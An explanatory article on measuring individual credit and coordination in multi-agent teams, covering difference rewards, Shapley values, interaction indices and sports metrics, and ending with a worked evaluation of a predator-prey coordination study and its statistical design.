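In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) studied six trained agents that collected apples in a game called Harvest. Five agents contributed about equally, but the sixth contributed almost nothing. It wandered around the map without picking apples and sometimes lost points by walking into the border. When the researchers removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450.

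### Taking one agent out

The difference reward compares the team's result with what the team would have achieved if one agent had done something else:

difference reward of i = team result − team result with i's action replaced by a default action

An agent's difference reward is the team's score minus the score the team would have gotten if that agent had taken a default action, which is often to do nothing. If a team collects 10 apples, but only 7 when one agent stands still, that agent's difference reward is 3.

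Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, turned this into a running score. At every step they made one copy of the game for each agent. They played the agents' real actions in the original, and in each copy they made one agent do nothing for that step. An agent's importance is the average difference in the team's reward:

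importance of i = average over steps of (reward − reward when i does nothing)

The researchers tested the importance score on Level-Based Foraging with three agents whose levels were fixed at 1, 2 and 3, and the agents' scores followed the same order. In ordinary foraging and in Robotic Warehouse, the scores also correlated strongly with each agent's individual rewards, which the agents never saw.

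The agreement in the warehouse is almost guaranteed. The team earns a reward only when a robot delivers a shelf. If that robot had stood still at the last step, the team would have earned no reward at that step, so the robot gets credit for the whole delivery, even though it could have delivered the shelf one step later. A teammate that cleared the aisle ten steps earlier gets no credit. The score can also undervalue sacrifice. In one StarCraft-style battle, the best strategy requires some marines to die early, and they get no credit for anything that happens afterwards.

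Mahjoub and colleagues used the score to investigate why MAA2C beat MAPPO on a foraging task. Importance was more evenly spread among MAA2C's agents, which they took as a sign of more cooperation. But the game gives agents new random levels in every episode, so agents that ignored each other could also have equal average importance. The comparison also came from a single training run.

### Averaging over every line-up

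The difference reward takes agents out of the full team only. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also covers smaller teams. Imagine adding the agents one at a time and recording how much each one raises the result when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

Shapley value of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

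The sum covers every group S that leaves out agent i. Here n is the number of agents, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the result when the agents in S play without the others.

Suppose agent A scores 0.2 alone, B scores 0.1 alone, and together they score 0.5. A third agent, C, never changes the result. In half of the possible joining orders, A joins before B and adds 0.2. In the other half, A joins after B and adds 0.4, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. B adds 0.1 when it joins before A and 0.3 when it joins after, so its value is 0.2. C's value is 0. These values add up to the team's score of 0.5. In general, Shapley values add up to the full team's result minus the result when every agent is absent.

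With many agents there are too many groups to test, so researchers estimate the values by sampling:

1. Shuffle the agents and take the group that comes before agent i.
2. Play one episode with that group plus i, and another with the group alone.
3. Record the difference, repeat M times and take the average.

The shuffle matters. Choosing every group with equal probability produces a different measure, the Banzhaf value.

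Heuillet and colleagues tested sampled Shapley values on three predators chasing one prey, using five separately trained teams and 1,000 samples per agent. When all the predators had the same speed, the ranking by Shapley value matched the ranking by number of catches. The researchers then set the predators' speeds to 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, against 1.3 for the prey, and the faster predators had higher Shapley values. The sampled values differed from the exact ones by an average of 5% in the first test and 8% for the two faster predators in the second. The difference was 53% for the slowest predator, but only because its value was close to zero.

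These tests show that the values track individual ability. They are weaker evidence that the values measure teamwork, because a predator that can outrun the prey needs no help to catch it.

### What "absent" means

All of these scores depend on what replaces the agent's usual play. Suppose a team wins 60% of its matches, but 40% if one agent stands still, 30% if that agent moves at random and gets in the way, and 55% if an average player takes its place. The agent's credit is then 20, 30 or 5 percentage points, respectively.

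Heuillet and colleagues compared three substitutes in Harvest: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying the action of a randomly chosen teammate. Agents' values differed by an average of 73.1 reward units between doing nothing and copying, and by 20.5 between copying and acting at random. These gaps are large, since splitting the team's reward of 450 equally among the five useful agents would give each 90.

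The values were highest when absent agents did nothing. Heuillet and colleagues preferred that option because they thought random agents lower the values by earning penalties and killing apple trees. That explanation doesn't fit the arithmetic of exact Shapley values. The full team's score is the same whichever substitute the researchers choose, so the values can be lower overall with random agents only if a team made up entirely of random agents scores more than a team that does nothing. The random agents may have picked some apples by accident.

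Doing nothing is not always a neutral baseline either. A goalkeeper that stands in the right place and blocks shots gets no credit if the "absent" goalkeeper also stands there. In Harvest, an agent that helps by leaving the last apples on a tree gets no credit for this, because an idle agent would leave them too. Mahjoub and colleagues also point out that some games have no do-nothing action. In *MACIE* (2025), absent agents follow a baseline policy that the researcher can choose to suit the question.

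The choice between removing an agent and replacing its model matters just as much for language models. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured credit in teams of GPT-5.4 agents on four sets of tasks. Some teams had an orchestrator that handed out the work. Removing the orchestrator can stop the whole system, so it receives much of the credit, while replacing its model with a weaker one keeps the role filled. The paper scored how evenly credit was spread, from 0 (all to one agent) to 1 (equal shares). On a crafting game, teams with an orchestrator scored 0.58 when agents were removed and 0.93 when their models were replaced.

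Lu and colleagues also tried a shortcut, in which a language model reads about the team and estimates how it would do without a given agent. On the crafting game, these estimates were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the reduced team failed. Stronger models were not consistently better.

Actually removing an agent can show that the team does better without it. Lu and colleagues ranked agents on 100 office tasks and tested the ranking on 200 others. On the new tasks, removing the agent whose absence had helped most in the first 100 raised the team's success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut the text it processed by 26.5%.

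### Equal credit, different teamwork

Two agents might achieve 0.6 together in each of three games. In the first, each agent achieves 0.3 alone. In the second, neither achieves anything alone. In the third, either agent can achieve 0.6 alone and the other adds nothing.

| Game | Each alone | Together | Difference reward of each | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate work | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
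| Both needed | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Either is enough | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The Shapley value, which measures each agent's credit, is 0.3 in every case. When both agents are needed, for example, an agent adds 0 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, which averages to 0.3. The interaction, which measures whether the agents mattered together, is the joint result minus the two solo results, as in the substitution tests but with absent agents in place of random ones.

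Difference rewards change from game to game, but each one is easy to misread on its own. In the third game, both agents get a difference reward of 0, as two idle agents would, even though the team would achieve nothing if both were absent. The sum of the difference rewards is more informative. With two agents, subtracting the team's result from this sum gives the interaction, provided the team scores 0 when both are absent.

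For larger teams, the Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over all the groups that the pair could join. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula, which goes back to Grabisch and Roubens in 1999:

I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that leaves out both agents. A positive index means the two agents complement each other, and a negative one means they duplicate each other's work. *Det-MASO* (2026) uses the exact index to examine how a trained team of agents divides the work of designing financial signals.

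Averaging can hide strong dependence. Suppose any two of three hunters can corner a prey, but one alone cannot. If the third hunter is absent, the first two need each other, and their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the third hunter is present, either of the first two can corner the prey with its help, and their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The two cases have equal weight, so the index is 0, the same as for hunters that work separately. A researcher should look at the interaction in each group as well as the average.

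Extending the index to groups of three brings other problems. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) shows that the extended index can switch between positive and negative as the number of agents needed for success grows. According to *Faith-Shap* (2022), the indices, unlike Shapley values, do not add up to the team's result.

### Scouts that collect nothing

*Beyond Task Performance* (Mendoza Barrionuevo, Yanes Luis and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these ideas to a simulated harbour clean-up. Two fast scout boats search for drifting plastic waste and add what they see to a shared map. Two slower foragers collect the waste but can see only the spot they are on. The researchers compared three ways of controlling the boats over the same 100 episodes. One used a trained policy, one used a greedy policy that always took the action with the highest immediate reward,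 and one searched in random directions, with foragers heading for the nearest known waste.

They measured an agent's marginal contribution as the share of the result that the team loses without it:

marginal contribution = (full team's result − result without the agent) / full team's result

To measure how much the foragers depended on the scouts, the researchers replaced a growing share of the scouts' actions with random ones and fitted a straight line to the waste collected at each share. The last column of the table shows how much the waste collected drops along that line between normal scouts and fully random ones.

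| Control | Waste collected | Share of the task in which a scout found the waste first | Loss without one scout | Loss without one forager | Drop with random scouts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98.7% | 94.6% | 10.9% | 3.6% | 40.6 |
| Greedy | 98.2% | 89.9% | 16.2% | 3.4% | 45.1 |
| Random search | 80.4% | 68.6% | 9.9% | 8.2% | 20.9 |

A tally of collected waste would give the scouts no credit, yet losing a scout reduced collection more than losing a forager under all three kinds of control. Similarly, in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), the largest language model had the highest Shapley value even in settings where the system did not choose it most often to do the task, because it also helped to judge the other models' plans.

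The trained team's two scouts seem to cover for each other. Without one scout, the team lost 10.8 percentage points of waste, so without either it would lose about 22 if their contributions simply added up. It lost about 41 when both were made to move at random, even though a scout moving at random still finds some waste.

Dependence between scouts and foragers did not show that the boats were paying attention to their teammates. The greedy boats took no account of their teammates, yet they were the most sensitive to bad scouting. Their foragers went only to waste already on the map, so they had little to do when the scouts failed.

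For fairness within a group, Mendoza Barrionuevo and colleagues used the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

Gini = Σ |c_i − c_j| / (2 × n² × average c)

Here c is the amount each agent collected, and the sum covers every ordered pair of agents. If two foragers collect 30 and 10 items, the index is 40 / (2 × 4 × 20) = 0.25. With two foragers, the index ranges from 0 when they collect equal shares to 0.5 when one collects everything. It fell during the episode for both the trained and the greedy foragers. The researchers suggest that the greedy foragers shared the work evenly because scouts found waste faster than one forager could collect it. Equal shares, like dependence, can therefore arise without agents adjusting to each other.

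### Credit from ordinary matches

Sports analysts usually cannot replay a match without a particular player, so they use plus-minus, which is the number of goals a team scores minus the number it concedes while that player is on the pitch. If the team scores 9 goals and concedes 4 in that time, the player's plus-minus is +5.

A weak player who always appears beside a star gets nearly the same score as the star. Adjusted plus-minus tries to correct this by finding the set of ratings that best fits every stretch of play between substitutions:

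goal difference = sum of own players' ratings − sum of opponents' ratings + error

The formula still cannot separate the contributions of two players who always play together. Researchers who test AI agents can avoid this problem by mixing teams at random, as the RoboCup pick-up games did. The formula also assumes that a team's strength is the sum of its players' ratings, so any effect of teamwork ends up in the error term unless the analyst includes a separate effect for each pair, as MacAlpine and Stone did.

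A pair's win rate still depends on how strong each member is individually. League of Legends' *The Champion Duo Awards* (2018) describes a search for the game's best pairs of characters. Ranking pairs by win rate mostly showed which character was strongest at the time, because that character was the "best" partner for almost every other character.

The Harmony Index compares a pair's win rate with how each member does without the other. Roman, Ari and Mell (2022), in *The Harmony Index*, define it for two agents as:

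Harmony Index = √[ (wins together / A's wins without B) × (wins together / B's wins without A) ]

All of these are win rates. An index above 1 means the pair does better together than its members do apart, on average. Roman and colleagues tested it on 1.67 million data points covering 90 characters from Heroes of the Storm, a five-a-side battle game. They kept only pairs with at least 1,000 data points and sorted them into four classes.

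| Class | Effect of playing together | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Both win more | 812 |
| Uplift | One wins more, the other less, with an overall gain | 581 |
| Depress | One wins more, the other less, with an overall loss | 579 |
| Discord | Both win less | 918 |

The best pair had individual win rates of 46.44% and 48.67% but won 60.81% of matches together, for an index of 1.28. The worst pair had individual win rates of 41.55% and 42.70% but won 30.49% of matches together, for an index of 0.72.

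Some of this is individual strength again. Suppose each character multiplies its team's odds of winning by the same amount whoever its teammates are. Two characters that each win 60% of their matches with average teammates would then win 69% together. Their index would be 1.15, which counts as Harmony, although neither affects how well the other plays. By the same calculation, the worst pair should win about 34.6% together, so the weakness of the two individual characters is enough to explain roughly two-thirds of the pair's drop.

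The best pair should win only 45.1% of its matches, 15.7 points below its actual rate. Chance typically moves a win rate by only about 1.6 points over 1,000 matches, so luck probably doesn't explain the gap. The characters' abilities may fit together well, but friends who practise together may also choose this pair more often than strangers do.

For larger teams, the index is the nth root of the product of the ratios for every pair, where n is the team's size. If every ratio is 1.1, the index is 1.1 for two agents and 1.46 for five, so its values are not comparable across team sizes. In a later paper under the same main title, Roman, Ari and Mell (2024) report that the index also predicts results in a separate analysis.

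### Credit for training and credit for judging

Many researchers calculate credit to train agents, not to evaluate them. A training signal only has to push each agent towards better actions, but a score for judging a team also has to be the right size and comparable between agents.

Some training signals don't measure how much each agent contributes to a win. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes the aristocrat utility, which compares the reward for an agent's action with the average reward over all its possible actions, weighted by how often it takes each one. This avoids having to choose a default action, and it helps the agent learn which of its actions are better than usual. But the scores average out to zero for every agent, however much it contributes.

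In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) tested both uses of credit in a simulation where eight ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight a spreading fire. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with different actions and the same random events. For training, each agent received a difference reward equal to the burning its water or firebreak prevented in the next step. Over eight training runs, the typical burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, was 20.9%, compared with 26.6% when all agents shared one reward.

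Moghaddasi also trained agents with credit from a learned critic, a network that estimates how the team's future reward depends on each agent's action. These agents had a burn score of 27.0%. To check this credit, Moghaddasi replayed each of an agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the fire at least 16 times. Four critics predicted the team's return well, explaining 91% to 95% of its variation, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and so did untrained critics.

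Such a critic's output would be a badly misleading measure of which teammates mattered. Replays also have limits, since even 256 per action gave results too noisy to rank an agent's actions. Using the same random events in both versions of a replay greatly reduces the noise. In a test of the one-step credit, using different random events made its variance 934 times larger.

A method's name can also be misleading about what it measures. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains language-model agents using rewards described as approximate Shapley values, but its formula computes a difference reward, subtracting the result without one agent from the full team's result. When two agents are both needed, this would give each of them 0.6 instead of their Shapley value of 0.3. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) explicitly uses the same kind of subtraction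 because it avoids testing every group of agents.

### The cost of each score

The table shows how many episodes each method needs if the researcher plays 1,000 for every line-up, or takes 1,000 samples per agent.

| Score | Episodes for n agents | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference rewards | 1,000 × (n + 1) | 6,000 | 11,000 | 21,000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 2 × 1,000 × n | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
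| Exact Shapley values and pair interactions | 1,000 × 2ⁿ | 32,000 | 1,024,000 | about 1 billion |

Heuillet and colleagues took about ten hours to estimate Shapley values by sampling for five Harvest agents on a desktop processor. Mahjoub and colleagues took about two hours to calculate exact Shapley values for a single step with 20 agents. Their importance score was much faster to calculate, but it needs enough memory for one copy of the game per agent.

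Plus-minus and the Harmony Index can be calculated from matches already played, provided there are enough of them. The 90 characters in Heroes of the Storm form 4,005 pairs, but only 2,890 appeared often enough for Roman and colleagues to include.

In the language-model teams, Lu and colleagues found that removing one agent at a time often ranked the agents similarly to methods that test many groups, which used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens. The rankings agreed much less on the office tasks, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.50. Two agents on the office team had the same job, so removing either one made little difference, and the one-at-a-time method gave most of the team almost no credit.

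## A complete evaluation from predictions to verdict

The predator-prey study behind several earlier examples began as a comparison of scores. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Hajji and colleagues, 2026), first released in January, measured how long hunts lasted and how much reward each side earned, and treated quick captures as a sign of good coordination. The October revision, renamed *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, measured coordination directly. On the smaller of two grids, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of 24 cases, but a pair achieved more than the sum of its members' separate contributions in only two cases.

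### Two ways to learn a hunt

Atif and colleagues asked whether agents coordinate better if they learn centrally. In their game, two predators hunt two prey, and either predator can make a capture alone. In independent Q-learning, each agent has its own table, which estimates the future reward of each of its five moves in every situation. In centralised Q-learning, each team has one table with estimates for all 25 combinations of its two members' moves.

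After central training, each predator chooses its own move. It averages each move's score over its teammate's possible moves, as if the teammate moved at random, and takes the move with the highest average. Suppose a prey has two exits, and the predators catch it only if they block different ones.

| | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| A goes left | 0 | 10 |
| A goes right | 10 | 0 |

For both predators, left and right each average 5, so the averages no longer show which combination in the table is best. If both predators break the tie by going left, the prey escapes on the right. The researchers therefore also tried joint execution, in which the predators take the best combination directly from the table.

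They trained agents on grids of 5 by 5 and 8 by 8 cells. Predators were slower than prey, equally fast, or faster, and stamina was limited or unlimited, which makes six settings. Each team could learn independently or centrally, so there were four pairings of methods and 24 cases on the small grid. Each case had ten training runs with different random seeds.

### Freezing the agents

The researchers froze the policies before measuring coordination, so the agents no longer learned or explored. In the earlier version, they had averaged results over the last 10,000 training episodes, when the agents were still learning and moved at random about 10% of the time.

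Measuring agents during training can produce false signs of teamwork. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) tested transfer entropy, which measures whether one agent's past helps predict another's next action. They paired agents from separate runs, so the agents could not have influenced each other. A sound test would give false positives in about 5% of such pairs. When the data covered all of training, the test gave false positives in 100.00% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another.

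All the agents explored a lot at first and less later. Their habits drifted over the same period, and this shared drift showed up as influence in the test. When Papadopoulos and Psannis left out the period when exploration was shrinking, the rates fell to 3.05% and 11.8%. The second rate is still too high, probably because many agents in that game were still changing their behaviour. Shuffling actions only within blocks of training time, which keeps the drift in the shuffled data, gave 5.25% and 5.50%. This is a useful alternative for studying agents while they learn.

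### The definition and the predictions

Atif and colleagues used seven measures. These four matter most for the verdict:

| Measure | Question | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Joint capture | Do the predators close in on prey together? | Random predators facing the same trained prey |
| Flanking | Do they close in from opposite sides? | Random predators facing the same trained prey |
| Interaction term | Does the pair achieve more than its members' separate contributions? | Teams with one or two random predators |
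| Dependence between moves | Does one predator's move help predict the other's? | Shuffled data |

To count as coordinated, a pair must have a positive interaction term and score higher than the random predators on joint capture or flanking. The definition does not require dependence between moves.

The researchers fixed their predictions in advance. Otherwise, they could have tried several measures and emphasised whichever one gave a positive result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) demonstrates this problem in an experiment on language models. The experiment tested for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, in 2,430 versions that varied details such as the model, the wording and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse.

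Vaccaro recommends publishing the hypotheses, main outcomes, statistical tests, thresholds and smallest meaningful effect before collecting data. Researchers can still report unexpected results, but they should label them exploratory and disclose any earlier trials. Disclosure matters here because Atif and colleagues had already published results from the larger grid, and those results may have influenced their predictions for it.

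### When a difference counts

The study counts a difference only if it meets three conditions:

- It goes in the same direction in at least 8 of the 10 seeds.
- Its p-value is below 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons.
- It reaches a minimum size.

The seed condition is weak by itself. If a measure is equally likely to rise or fall in each seed, it will rise in at least eight of ten seeds about 5.5% of the time, and move in the same direction in at least eight about 11% of the time.

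The correction is necessary because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. With seven independent measures and no real effects, at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 about 30% of the time. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The earlier version of the study used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that is not significant.

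The minimum size excludes trivial differences. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, note that even a negligible difference becomes statistically significant with enough runs. They recommend reporting an interval for the size of the difference, which is more informative than a p-value alone.

### Joint captures without a joint advantage

On the small grid, the trained predators differed clearly from the random ones, but not always in the direction that teamwork would suggest.

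| Comparison on the small grid | Cases out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Caught prey together more often than random predators | 20 |
| Flanked prey less often than random predators | 21 |
| Achieved more than the sum of their parts | 2 |

Teamwork would have appeared nearly everywhere if measured only by joint captures, but almost nowhere if measured only by flanking. Two predators that simply run at the same prey could produce both results, because they will often arrive together from the same side. Random predators sometimes end up on opposite sides by accident.

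Only two of the 24 cases had a positive interaction term, so at most two could meet the full definition. Centrally trained predators coordinated no more than independent ones, and central learning led to worse results for both predators and prey.

Joint execution had one clear success, cutting capture time by 42% when the prey were faster and stamina was unlimited. Even then, the pair did not meet the full definition of coordination. Part of the gain may have come from better individual moves. A predator that averages over its teammate's moves plans as if that teammate acts at random, and joint execution removes this handicap even when the predators don't need to work together.

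Joint execution also changes what the result means, because both moves now come from one table and the two predators are more like one agent with two bodies than two agents adjusting to each other. Comparing joint execution with averaging shows how much averaging lowers performance. To find out whether the predators gain from working together, a researcher still has to compare them with predators that hunt well but separately.

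### A programming default that looked like teamwork

Four agents can occupy a 5-by-5 grid in at most 25⁴, or about 390,000, arrangements. On an 8-by-8 grid, the maximum is 64⁴, or about 16.8 million. With 25 combinations of moves for each arrangement, a central table for the larger grid needs about 419 million entries, before allowing for obstacles or stamina. In the earlier version, agents trained for 40,000 episodes of at most 200 steps, or at most 8 million steps. Even if every step had filled a new entry, training would have filled less than 2% of the table.

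Entries that training never reaches keep their starting values. If all of an agent's moves have the same value, the program has to break the tie, commonly by taking the first move on the list. Two predators with this default will make the same move in an unfamiliar situation, though neither is responding to the other.

Suppose half of the moments a researcher groups together are unfamiliar, and in these both predators go up by default. In the other half, each predator independently goes up or right with equal probability. Across all the moments, their moves share about 0.07 bits of information. If the predators instead broke ties between up and right at random, their moves would share none. On the larger grid, a shared tie-breaking habit like this raised the measured dependence without any teamwork.

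The default affected the scores too. Atif and colleagues found that on the larger grid, the program's tie-breaking rule still decided which learning method won after training. Researchers can easily overlook such details. Gorsane and colleagues compared published QMIX results on one StarCraft map and found that they differed even when the papers matched on game version, training time and every other reported detail.

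This finding also raises doubts about the earlier version's conclusions. On the 8-by-8 grid with equal speeds, hunts lasted an average of 24.9 steps when both sides had learned independently and 48.6 when both had learned centrally. The researchers suggested that a shared table made fresh predators wait for tired teammates. When independent predators faced centrally trained prey, hunts lasted 113.2 steps, which the researchers described as a breakdown in coordination. But these predators had learned by the same method as those that needed 24.9 steps, so the prey may just have been better at escaping. In the revision, however, central learning made prey worse at escaping. The published results don't establish why this changed, but tie-breaking is a plausible cause.

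The revision recommends three checks before trusting such a comparison. Researchers should test trained and random agents against the same random opponents, to confirm that the trained agents learned something. They should measure how many of the possible situations the agents met in training, and they should make every method break ties in the same way.

### How many seeds

Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten training runs, the number Atif and colleagues used. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how using too few runs can lead a researcher to miss a real difference or find one that doesn't exist. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which comparing single summary scores from five runs gave a false positive more than half the time. Such a high rate is expected if researchers ignore uncertainty, because one of two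 equally good methods will nearly always have the higher average.

Correcting for many measures makes it harder to get a significant result from ten seeds. In the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which the earlier version of the predator-prey study used, the smallest possible p-value depends on how many seeds show a difference in the same direction. The table shows how many comparisons the Bonferroni correction allows before that p-value is no longer significant.

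| Seeds that agree | Smallest possible p-value | Most comparisons it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.0020 | 25 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.0039 | 12 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.0098 | 5 |

If a researcher corrected for all 24 cases, one seed with the opposite result could be enough to keep a finding from being significant. Correcting for seven measures in each case, or 168 tests, would require at least 13 seeds, even if all their results went in the same direction. With five seeds, the p-value cannot fall below 0.0625, so no result can be significant. A researcher should therefore choose a small number of main measures before working out how many seeds they need.

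Ten runs can also miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which about 5% of an algorithm's runs do very badly. A set of ten runs will miss all of these failures about 60% of the time, which makes the algorithm look better and more reliable than it is. In that example, getting an accurate average took about 30 runs.

Pairing makes better use of the same runs. A researcher gives both methods the same seeds and analyses the difference for each seed:

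variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If both methods have a standard deviation of 10 steps and their results have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 6.3 steps, compared with 14.1 for unpaired runs. Unpaired runs would need five times as many seeds for the same precision. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes that pairing helps only when results correlate positively across seeds. Patterson and colleagues suggest separate seeds for the agents and the game, because two methods with the same seed may use up random numbers at different rates and then start from different positions.

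### An order for the tests

Cheap tests that could invalidate later ones should come first. For a team of game-playing agents, a reasonable order is:

1. Write down the definition of teamwork, the predictions, the main measures and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Check whether a solo agent or a fixed script can do as well as the team.
3. Train enough seeds for the planned number of tests, then freeze the policies. Check what the agents have learned, which situations they have met and how they break ties.
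4. Play the team, random agents and, if possible, skilled agents that ignore their teammates against the same trained opponents.
5. Replace teammates and calculate the interaction term to find out whether the members gain from playing together.
6. Compare the chosen behaviours with those of the baseline teams.
7. Move or replace a teammate in staged situations to find out whether the others adjust, and use partners from other training runs to check for private conventions.
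8. Correct for the number of tests, and report every planned measure, including those that found nothing.

Patterson and colleagues recommend a high-performing baseline in addition to random agents, such as an agent with information that the others lack. In the predator-prey game, this could be a planner that knows where the prey will run. If the planner catches prey only slightly faster than two separate hunters do, the game offers little reward for coordination, and we should expect a small interaction term.

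Probes, measures of roles and credit scores can help explain a positive result, but they cannot replace the tests of benefit and adjustment.

### When the measures disagree

If the measures disagree, the pattern of results is more useful than an average, because it suggests what to test next.

| Pair gains from playing together | Behaviour looks more cooperative than the baseline | Likely reading | Next test |
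|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Coordination | Move a teammate to check that the others adjust |
| Yes | No | A kind of teamwork the measures missed, or a gain that comes from the rules | Watch the matches for other patterns, then test them on new seeds |
| No | Yes | Agents reacting to the same event, or adjusting without benefit | Move the teammate while keeping the event the same |
| No | No | No evidence of coordination | Check that the test could have detected a realistic effect |

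Most of the predator-prey cases fall in the third row because joint captures were common but a joint gain was rare. They count as uncoordinated under the full definition. A more informative verdict would add that the predators often converged on the same prey without measurable benefit.

### Is the definition too strict?

Some drug trials have a similar rule, under which a treatment must improve two or more outcomes to count as effective. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls these outcomes co-primary endpoints and notes that requiring an effect on all of them lowers the chance of wrongly concluding that a drug works. With two outcomes, if the drug affects neither and the tests are independent, two tests at the 5% level will both give a false positive only 0.25% of the time.

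However, the rule also misses more real effects. If a real effect shows up in 80% of seeds, the chance that at least eight of ten seeds show it is about 68%. A team that has to pass two such tests will pass both only about 46% of the time if the tests are independent, even before any correction. A team that narrowly fails may therefore still be coordinating.

Loosening both tests to the 22% level would keep the overall false positive rate at 5% only if neither effect is real. In the predator-prey game, predators can catch prey together just by chasing the same one, so the interaction term is often the only protection against a wrong verdict. At the looser level, its test would give a false positive 22% of the time.

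Requiring a gain is reasonable, but the interaction term is an imperfect test of it because it can penalise agents that also adapt well to random partners. The requirement for joint capture or flanking is harder to defend. With two prey on the grid, the best plan may be for each predator to chase a different one. A pair that did this by watching each other would be coordinating but could fail both behavioural tests.

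Some limitations that Atif and colleagues list also make a negative verdict less certain. They tried joint execution only with centrally trained predators, and only in four of the six settings. They did not tune the learning parameters for each method or test other starting values for the tables. On the larger grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, most pairings were still changing when training ended, with hunts growing 7 to 12 steps longer over the last 50,000 episodes. Up to 21% of those hunts reached the 200-step limit, so it is unknown how much longer they might have lasted.

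To test whether the predators had finished learning, the researchers also froze them and trained new prey against them. If the new prey learn to escape much better, the predators still have weaknesses. This test was inconclusive on the larger grid and in the settings with limited stamina, so the negative verdict is strongest for the small grid with unlimited stamina. The verdict also applies to a game in which one predator can catch the prey alone.

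A better definition would still require a gain but would count any adjustment that produces it. The researcher could replay a hunt with one predator moved closer to the left-hand prey. If its partner then switches to the right-hand prey, and the pair finishes sooner than when the partner keeps its original target, the predators are coordinating even though they never hunt side by side.
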